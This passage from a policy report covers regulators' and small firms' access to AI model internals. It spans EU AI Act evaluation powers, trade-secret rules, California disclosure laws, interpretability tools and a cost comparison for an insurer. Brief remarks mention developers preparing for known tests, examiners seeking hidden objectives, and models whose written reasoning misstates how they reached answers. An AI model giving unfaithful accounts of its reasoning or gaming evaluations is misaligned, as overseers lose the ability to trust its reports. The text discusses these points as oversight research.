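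If those answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. This power, set out in the European Commission's *Article 92*, covers access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

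Those words left room for dispute about how much of a model's internals the Commission could examine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) removes most of that doubt. It lets the Commission require access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure on which the model runs, as well as the means to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model. The regulation doesn't define "system state", but the term would naturally include activations, so examiners could probably run interventions.

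Examiners can be given as much access as any of the developer's employees, and the developer must not impose constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a developer can't offer an interface too slow to use. It can also have the developer switch off logs that would show what the examiners were doing. This makes cheating harder, because a developer can't easily prepare for tests it doesn't know about.

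The Commission can request only access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, so it can't collect weights just in case they prove useful. But a developer can't refuse access simply because the information is secret. Anyone who receives usable weights and the code to run them can work out the model's architecture, which METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

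### How the Commission must treat secrets

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to keep confidential any trade secrets they receive, including source code. Authorities may request only what they strictly need, must store it securely, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Outside experts whom the Commission appoints must follow the same rules.

In formal proceedings, the Commission decides whether a claim of secrecy is valid. It can require a company to justify the claim document by document, supply a redacted version, and briefly describe each redaction. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose confidential material if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure. The company then has a week to object, and the Commission must give reasons if it goes ahead.

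OpenAI and Anthropic decide what to redact from the reports of evaluators they give access to, whereas a company under investigation by the Commission has to convince someone else that a redaction is justified.

Finding independent experts will be difficult. Before appointing one, the European Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but it will count against many of the people with the most practice in examining closed models, since METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all announced agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. The developer can also object to an expert.

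### The first requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and used Article 91 to request information the same month. Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. His firm represents AI providers, so he probably saw some of the requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which may be when the news became public.

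Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to unnamed developers, reportedly including some of the most advanced, and covered security, external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), a Commission spokesman confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, but did not name them.

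Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. The requests do not mean that any company has broken the law. The reported uses of the new powers all concern documents and information. None involves a demand for weights or internal access under Article 92, so nobody yet knows how a developer would respond to one.

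The Commission is at least preparing for such a demand. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test advanced models itself and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and evaluation.

### Weights without an explanation

The Court of Justice recognised that CK could receive a complete formula and still not understand why the company had scored her as it did. A regulator that receives a model's weights has even more difficulty understanding why the model produced a given output, because the weights are billions of unlabelled numbers.

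Publishing a model's weights removes secrecy as a barrier, but explaining the model still takes further work. Anyone can download Gemma-2-2B, yet researchers have explained only a small part of what it does.

A regulator with the weights of a closed model would still need the same computing power and analyst hours to interpret it, and the European AI Office has few people who could do the work. A lawful order to hand over the weights could therefore lead to no finding.

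The Commission could avoid much of this expense by requesting, along with the weights, any transcoders and feature labels that the developer's own staff use to study the model. It can probably do so, because it may be given the same access as an employee. The regulation doesn't mention such tools, and the examiners would have to check that the developer had labeled the features honestly. But checking a sample of existing labels takes much less time than building a feature dictionary from scratch.

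A developer that has never built interpretability tools has none to hand over. The Act requires documentation and tests, but a developer can write documentation and run behavioural tests without understanding the mechanisms inside its model. Access laws might slightly discourage interpretability research, since a company that finds a worrying feature creates a record that a regulator can later demand. But a company that can explain its model may find it easier to persuade a regulator that the model is safe.

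An explanation doesn't always require disclosure, either. The applicant in the credit example learned that smaller debts would have led to approval without seeing the model's weights. Lawmakers therefore have to choose whether to require explanations or disclosure. If they want people to be able to contest decisions, they can require counterfactuals and let an authority query the model enough to check them. Examiners looking for hidden objectives need access to the model's internals, as well as the time and training to use it.

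### Firms that build on a model

A company that builds a product on someone else's model may have to explain decisions without knowing much about how the model works. For example, a bank that rents its scoring system may owe its customers explanations under Article 86 from December 2027 at the latest.

Under Article 53 of the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give firms that integrate it into their products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The minimum information required includes the model's architecture and number of parameters. But the duty is subject to trade secret protection, so a developer may claim that the exact architecture is a trade secret. Developers of open-source models are exempt under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk.

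The developer first decides what to withhold. A firm that thinks it has received too little information can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a channel for such complaints, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the firm can give its views before the Commission closes the proceedings, but it gains no right to look inside the model.

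Even full documentation would do little to explain a particular answer. Knowing that a model has 60 layers does not tell a bank why the model gave an applicant a score of 0.46. To find out, the bank needs permission to run many variations of the application through the model. An ordinary contract for an online service usually allows this if the bank pays for the queries. This again favours counterfactuals over internal analysis.

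When the high-risk rules take effect, the provider of a high-risk system will also have to give deployers instructions that help them interpret its output. These instructions should be more useful to the bank than a parameter count, though how specific they will be is not yet known.

### What the public receives

The public in the EU receives a summary of the data used to train a model, for which the Commission has published a template. *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), says the summary lists the main data collections and explains other sources, partly so that copyright holders can exercise their rights. Someone who finds medical forums on the list can reasonably guess that the model was trained on medical advice, but the summary can't show whether the model relied on that advice for a particular answer.

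Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary doesn't by itself prove a breach.

California has two laws of its own, both in effect since January 2026. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report on their assessments of those risks when they release a new frontier model. A developer may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

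The retention rule lets an investigator later compare the retained material with the published version. Until then, the developer decides what to leave out, and readers have only its description of what is missing. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to explain how its model reaches an answer, so a developer could comply in full with a document based entirely on tests of the model's behaviour.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal information. Unlike SB 53, the law has no express exception for trade secrets. xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak.

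The dispute depends heavily on how much detail "high-level" requires. A competitor would learn almost nothing from a statement that a company used public web pages and licensed books, but a list of every source and its share of the total would be part of the training recipe. Neither would show how a model produces an answer, so the outcome matters much more to copyright holders and competitors than to interpretability researchers.

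### Too much secrecy or too little

Critics of trade secrecy can cite Dun & Bradstreet, which used it for years against a person who wanted to know why she couldn't have a €10 phone contract. Diogo Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, argues that laws and practices treating trade secrets as an "automatic shield" need revision. The Court of Justice has ended the automatic protection, but a company can still gain time with a weak claim because the applicant has to wait for someone to reject it. BEUC proposes that a deployer who refuses an explanation under Article 86 should have to give reasons within a short, fixed period. That would cost little and would help people who can't wait five years.

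Companies have a case too, because explanations can reveal more than they seem to. Suppose that a credit score is a weighted sum of 20 inputs, and an applicant passes when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ ≥ t

A precise counterfactual gives a combination of inputs that scores exactly the pass mark, t, so each one provides an equation. Dividing each equation by t leaves 20 unknown weights. Twenty applicants who pooled their explanations could generally work out the whole rule, and a competitor could do the same with 20 fake applicants. The company can make this harder by rounding its figures, but rounding also makes the explanations less exact.

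A deep network is much harder to copy in this way because its boundary between approval and refusal can curve, so 20 points reveal little about the rest of it. The simple formula, which is the easiest to explain, is therefore also the easiest to steal. This gives a company that fears imitation a reason to prefer the network, even though a right to explanation should encourage it to use the simple formula.

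When the Commission demands a large model's weights, the developer risks a leak that would cost it far more than a leaked credit formula would cost Dun & Bradstreet. Leaked weights could not be made secret again, and a developer that has had to switch off its logs would find it harder to prove where the leak came from. Article 78 requires secure storage, but the Commission has yet to show that it can protect files that intelligence services would like to steal. Examining the weights on the developer's own machines wherever possible would be safer, and the regulation allows it.

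A counterfactual explanation rarely requires a company to reveal anything valuable, so individual applicants still face too much secrecy in practice, mostly because of delay. Secrecy is no longer the Commission's main legal obstacle, and its shortage of specialists will probably limit it more. Independent researchers gain the least, because none of these laws entitles them to examine the internals of a closed model.

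## What smaller organisations can afford

No law entitles a small firm to see inside a supplier's closed model, so what the firm can examine depends on which model it uses. A firm that rents a closed model through an interface receives only text and sometimes the probabilities of possible next tokens. It can test the model only by giving it inputs and checking the outputs. Staff time runs short first, because someone who knows the business has to write the test cases and judge the answers.

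A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own or rented machines can read every weight and activation. Probes cost almost nothing to run, so the firm is more likely to lack someone who can tell a real result from a spurious one than the money to run them.

A university or non-profit research group can see just as much of an open-weight model and usually has someone who knows which parts to examine. Experienced researchers' time limits its work on small models, and computing power limits its work on large ones. David Bau directs a shared computing service for such groups. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, he explains that researchers can look at billions of signals from a network within minutes, and that the challenge is sifting through them.

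These are the main options, roughly in order of how much expertise they take.

| Option | What it needs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing from outside | Test cases and staff who know the right answers | How often the model errs on inputs like those tested | Inputs nobody tried |
| A simpler, readable model | Labelled examples and some engineering | The exact reason for every result | Whether a larger model would do better |
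| A probe | An open-weight model and labelled examples | That the activations contain some information | Whether the model uses it |
| Published tools and feature dictionaries | A supported open-weight model and a trained analyst | A testable account of one answer | Other prompts and other models |
| Shared access to large open models | Programming skill and data that may leave the building | Results of experiments on models too big to rent | Closed models |
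| A paid service | Money and, usually, the model's weights | Whatever the supplier and customer agree to test | Confirmation by someone with no stake in the sale |

### Testing from outside

Suppose that a 40-person insurer uses a language model to sort 40,000 claims letters a year into categories such as motor, home and injury. Two claims handlers could label 1,000 randomly chosen letters and compare their labels with the model's. If the model made no mistakes on n letters, the highest error rate p that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) comes from

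(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

For 1,000 letters, p is about 0.3%, or 120 letters a year. The insurer learns this without examining any activations. It can also change the name, postcode or spelling in a letter and check whether the category changes.

The estimate holds only for letters like those in the sample, and only until the supplier changes the model. A kind of letter that occurs once in every 10,000 would probably not appear in the sample.

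### A model simple enough to read

A small insurer may not need a language model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. She pointed out that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model it explains, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate, citing a short list of rules based on age, sex and number of past offences. It predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial scoring tool that American courts use.

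Critics reply that such examples come from tables whose columns already mean something, whereas a letter is a string of words whose meaning depends on their order. Rudin made her claim about accuracy mainly for tables of that kind, though her group has also built readable image classifiers. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton had already argued that a simple formula stops being readable when it has thousands of inputs. Another objection, which Rudin accepts, is that readable models can take more effort to build. *Transparent AI* (2025) lists development time and specialist skills among the things organisations often can't spare.

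For sorting letters, a readable model can be a list of words, each with a weight for every category. In an invented example, "pipe" adds 2.1 to the score for water damage, "burst" adds 1.8 and "ceiling" adds 0.9, so a letter containing all three words scores 4.8. The model would misread "no pipe burst, the wind took the roof" because it ignores the "no". A list of several thousand words is too long to understand as a whole, which is Lipton's objection, but an employee can still read the few weights that decided one letter.

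The insurer should try the word list before paying to explain a larger model. If the list reliably sorts 90% of letters, the language model only has to handle 4,000 letters a year instead of 40,000.

### Free tools and borrowed computers

An organisation that needs to look inside a language model no longer has to write its own software. In May 2025 Anthropic released a free library for making attribution graphs, along with a web interface hosted by Neuronpedia. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs for Gemma use transcoders from Gemma Scope, so Google DeepMind had already paid for the expensive step of training them.

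*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that covers every step after the transcoder is trained, from building a graph to testing it on the model. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the library keeps part of each one on disk and loads it only when needed. This lets a single GPU handle models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for the largest model in earlier open-source work. People without a GPU can use Neuronpedia or, for small models, Google's Colab service.

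Lindsey and colleagues reported in their 2025 review that people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. They also describe a university study by Hanna and Mueller of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with only a billion parameters. Hanna and Mueller examined how the model reads "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". They found features that track where a clause ends, and changing those features changed how the model continued the sentence.

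Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours in small models are often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tools also work only on models for which someone has trained transcoders. If a firm has fine-tuned its model, the published transcoders may fit it less well, and the firm would have to check.

Research groups can run experiments on larger models through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a remote computing service that Northeastern University developed with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois (NDIF, *The Fabric*). A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary laptop with NNsight, a free programming library. The library postpones the calculation and sends it to the remote machines as a graph of operations (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). The model is already loaded there, and many researchers use the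 same copy.

NDIF hosts various sizes of Llama 3.1 as well as DeepSeek-R1 models, and access requires only a free key. The biggest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. Without NDIF, a group would have to rent at least 11 H100 chips to load it, at about $30 an hour, or $22,000 a month if it kept them running. The available sizes change, so a group has to check before planning a project around one.

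The insurer's real letters contain names, injuries and bank details, so pasting them into a public website or sending them to a university's machines would be unwise. The insurer could use invented letters there to learn the methods, then run the library on a GPU it controls to study the real ones.

### Rakuten's filter for personal data

The best-documented commercial use of sparse autoencoders comes from Rakuten, a large Japanese internet company. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports the results. Its 12 authors come from Goodfire, which was selling the method, and Rakuten, which had chosen to use it.

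The team ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model, only to process the messages. They used a sparse autoencoder to convert its layer 12 activations into 32,768 features, and trained a classifier on these to mark which tokens were personal data. To protect customers, they trained the classifier only on invented messages, but it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of marked items that really are personal data) and recall R (the share of personal data that the system marks):

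F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The probe scored 96%. If its errors were evenly split, it would miss 40 of every 1,000 personal details and raise 40 false alarms. The same Llama model scored 51% when the team asked it to find the personal data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the prompted model, because it had only instructions, while the probe had learned from labelled examples.

The more useful comparison is with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire's team fine-tuned for the task. It matched the probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when partial matches counted. The team says that firms shouldn't use probes in some contexts and that fine-tuning is a powerful alternative. It prefers probes where a firm expects to add more checks later, because each new probe can reuse activations the system has already calculated.

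The result also goes against most earlier work, which found that probes on autoencoder features usually do no better than probes on ordinary activations. Goodfire's team found that the autoencoder probes did better in nearly all experiments, except on English-only data. They suggest several reasons, including the large difference between the invented and real messages, but they haven't established which matters. An insurer whose messages are all in English should therefore start with an ordinary probe.

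Goodfire reports in a research post that the cost was a tenth of GPT-5 Mini's and a five-hundredth of Claude Opus 4.1's for comparable accuracy. Its summary for customers gives a range of 15 to 500 times cheaper. Savings like these matter to a company with 44 million monthly users in Japan. The insurer's letters come to about 40 million tokens a year, assuming 1,000 tokens each including instructions. Checking them with a language model at $2 per million tokens would cost $80, so a tenfold reduction would save only $72 a year.

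The kind of help Rakuten received is expensive. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, says the company's bespoke projects can easily reach seven figures. Its newer product, Silico, costs enterprise customers $1,000 per user per month, with special pricing and grants planned for safety work. Silico includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. A firm needs a model's weights to use such a tool, so it can't use one on a closed model it rents. It also needs someone who can check the agent's conclusions.

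### A first-year budget for the insurer

The insurer could test a closed model from outside, run an open-weight model with a probe, or hire an analyst to trace how an open-weight model reaches its answers. The probe would flag letters the model has probably put in the wrong category, so that a person can check them.

The budget uses the October H100 price of $2.74 an hour. The specialist costs $250,000 a year, or $125 an hour, based on the $200,000 that Anthropic's fellows receive plus 25% for the employer's costs. The other rates, $40 an hour for a claims handler and $100 for a software engineer, are assumptions.

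Testing from outside takes 67 hours of labelling (two handlers each label 1,000 letters at two minutes a letter) and 80 hours of engineering, plus four hours of review each month. The probe requires another 1,000 labelled letters, six more weeks of engineering and a week of a specialist's time. The full-time analyst also does the engineering.

| First-year cost | Testing from outside | Open-weight model with a probe | Full-time analyst |
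|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling letters | $2,700 | $5,400 | $5,400 |
| Monthly review | $1,900 | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| Engineer | $8,000 | $32,000 | $0 |
| Specialist | $0 | $5,000 | $250,000 |
| Queries or chips | $100 | $1,400 | $5,500 |
| Total | $12,700 | $45,700 | $262,800 |
| Per letter | $0.32 | $1.14 | $6.57 |

A claims handler who took one minute per letter could sort all 40,000 by hand, without a language model, for about $26,700. An analyst would cost the insurer almost ten times as much. Even the probe costs more than sorting by hand in the first year, though its cost falls by $24,000 in the second, when the engineer has finished setting up the model.

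Computing adds little to the totals if the insurer rents a chip for two hours each working day and sorts the letters in batches. Renting the chip continuously for a year would cost $24,000, even though the sorting takes less than half an hour of computing at the speed assumed earlier.

The engineer's hours are the least certain figure. If setting up the open-weight model took twelve weeks instead of six, the total in the middle column would rise to $69,700. The insurer also may not need the probe, because the probability that the model assigns to its chosen category may identify doubtful letters nearly as well. Some closed models provide this probability through their interface.

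The full-time analyst becomes affordable if several insurers share one. They could all use the same open-weight model and split the analyst's pay and the chips equally, while each insurer labels and reviews its own letters. In the probe option, they would share the six weeks of setup and the specialist's week of work.

| Firms sharing | Probe, cost per firm | Analyst, cost per firm | Analyst's hours per firm |
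|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45,700 | $262,800 | 2,000 |
| 5 | $22,500 | $58,400 | 400 |
| 10 | $19,600 | $32,900 | 200 |
| 20 | $18,200 | $20,100 | 100 |

At least fourteen insurers would have to share the analyst for each to pay less than it would for sorting by hand. With fourteen, each would get 143 hours of the analyst's time a year, enough for about 12 explanations at the earlier estimate of 12 hours each, including testing. The actual number would probably be lower, because the estimate came from prompts of a few dozen words, and a claims letter of several hundred words would produce a much larger graph.

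Sharing works better for the probe, but the savings level off after about five firms. Each insurer still has to check that the probe works on its own letters, and the firms would have to keep their customers' data separate.

### Surveys of small firms

Surveys give only indirect evidence about what keeps small organisations from doing interpretability work, because they ask about using AI in general. The largest source is Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which asked firms that had considered using AI why they didn't. According to AI World, about 70% cited a lack of relevant skills, the most common answer.

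That figure applies only to a small group of firms, those that considered AI and decided against it. They made up 11.1% of the EU firms covered in 2025, according to BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce. Of all the firms covered, 7.76% cited a lack of expertise. Euronews (2026) reports from the same data that among firms with 50 to 249 employees, 10.51% cited a lack of expertise and 5.67% cited cost. Eurostat left out firms with fewer than ten people and the whole financial sector, so the survey would not have included the 40-person insurer.

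Other surveys give more mixed results. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* covers more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries and names time, maintenance costs and skills as obstacles to using digital tools, but its sample isn't representative. In Ireland, *Drivers of AI adoption and investment intentions* (2026) links firms' current use of AI mainly to how much they know about it, while finance, security and skills strongly influence their plans. The Australian Government's *AI adoption insights* lists trust as the main barrier, ahead of cost and skills.

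*Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) is the closest match to the insurer's situation. It reports a survey of finance practitioners about using AI to track cyber threats. Half of them rated trust in AI recommendations a major challenge, and another 28.6% a significant one. The researchers conclude that a shortage of people who understand both security and machine learning leaves organisations reliant on vendors. This evidence is thin, because all the reported percentages are consistent with only 14 respondents, so "half" may mean seven people.

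None of these surveys looks at interpretability separately, and none reports a lack of access to model internals as a barrier. However, a firm that has never tried to look inside a model would be unlikely to mention that barrier. Skills come up more consistently than price, which fits the insurer's budget, where people account for nearly all the cost. *Transparent AI* suggests that some people resist transparency because it could expose errors and biases in how they already work, a motive that firms might not admit in a survey.

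### What the AI Act relaxes for small firms

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, makes compliance easier for small and medium-sized enterprises and for a new group called small mid-caps. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by the industry association ACT, describes small mid-caps as companies with under 750 employees and €150 million in turnover.

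An enterprise counts as small or medium-sized only if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. An insurer with 40 employees can collect a lot of premiums, so it might exceed the financial limits and have to rely on the rules for small mid-caps.

Most of the relief goes to firms that develop high-risk systems:

| Subject | What the amended Act allows | What still applies |
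|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | A simplified form, which official assessors must accept | The firm must cover every required element |
| Quality management | Procedures in proportion to the firm's size, with further simplification for most small and medium-sized firms | The same rigour and level of protection |
| Fines | For small mid-caps, the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover | The duties themselves |
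| Testing under supervision | Priority access to the EU-level scheme, if the AI Office sets one up | The rules for selling the finished system |

A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a maximum fine of €3 million (3% of its turnover) for many breaches, instead of €15 million. Small and medium-sized firms already had this lower cap.

Developers and users of all sizes also have a lighter duty to train their staff. They must take steps to help their employees understand AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Member states have until August 2027 to set up at least one national testing scheme.

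The amendments don't make a model easier to explain. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's briefing, stresses that the underlying obligations remain unchanged despite the later deadlines. The right to an explanation has no exception for small firms, so a small lender that refuses someone credit will owe the same explanation as a large bank once the rules apply.

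Sorting letters is probably not a high-risk use. The Act classes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, so the insurer would face much heavier duties if it used the same model to set health premiums. If the model rejected claims by itself, customers could ask for an explanation under the GDPR.

Another amendment may help small developers more than any simplified form. When a firm builds a high-risk system on someone else's model, the firm and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. If a supplier's finished system becomes high-risk in another firm's hands, the supplier must tell that firm about the system's known limitations and failure modes and give it targeted access for testing. The European Union has also made breaches of these duties punishable by fines.

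A supplier of a finished system can avoid the duty to help by stating clearly that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. "Targeted technical access" for testing probably means more queries and better documentation in most cases, and a supplier will surely resist reading it as a right to see activations. A firm that only uses a system, like the insurer, isn't a party to these agreements.

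### Relying on the supplier's word

The insurer's budget supports the view that small firms rarely need to analyse a model's internals. The insurer mainly needs to know whether its model sorts letters correctly and treats customers equally, and it can check both from the model's outputs. Goyal and colleagues likewise found that extra queries helped more than access when measuring how differently a model treats two groups. Lindsey and colleagues say that researchers have found several important problems through purely behavioural experiments, including models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reach an answer. They think behavioural analysis may sometimes be enough to infer the mechanism too.

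But a firm that tests only from outside depends on its supplier for everything its tests don't cover. The supplier may replace the model with a version that passes the old tests but fails on letters nobody thought to include, or may know about a weakness and not mention it. The insurer can't tell a careful supplier from a careless one until something goes wrong.

Moving to an open-weight model removes part of that dependence. The insurer can keep the same version for as long as it likes, and an outside expert can examine it without the developer's permission. The insurer still has to take the developer's word about the training data. It would also be unlikely to find a hidden fault by itself, since even a full-time analyst could explain only a tiny fraction of 40,000 decisions a year.

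Testing from outside is enough for sorting letters, and the insurer would do better to spend any extra money on more test cases. Dependence is a greater worry for a small lender or clinic, where a rare error can do serious harm and the person affected may never learn of it. Such organisations have more reason to choose a readable or open-weight model, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

Small firms can also reduce the dependence by negotiating contract terms that give them notice before the supplier changes the model, time to rerun their tests on the new version, and a list of known faults. A single 40-person firm may not get all of this, but a trade association negotiating for a hundred such firms would have a better chance and could also afford the analyst.
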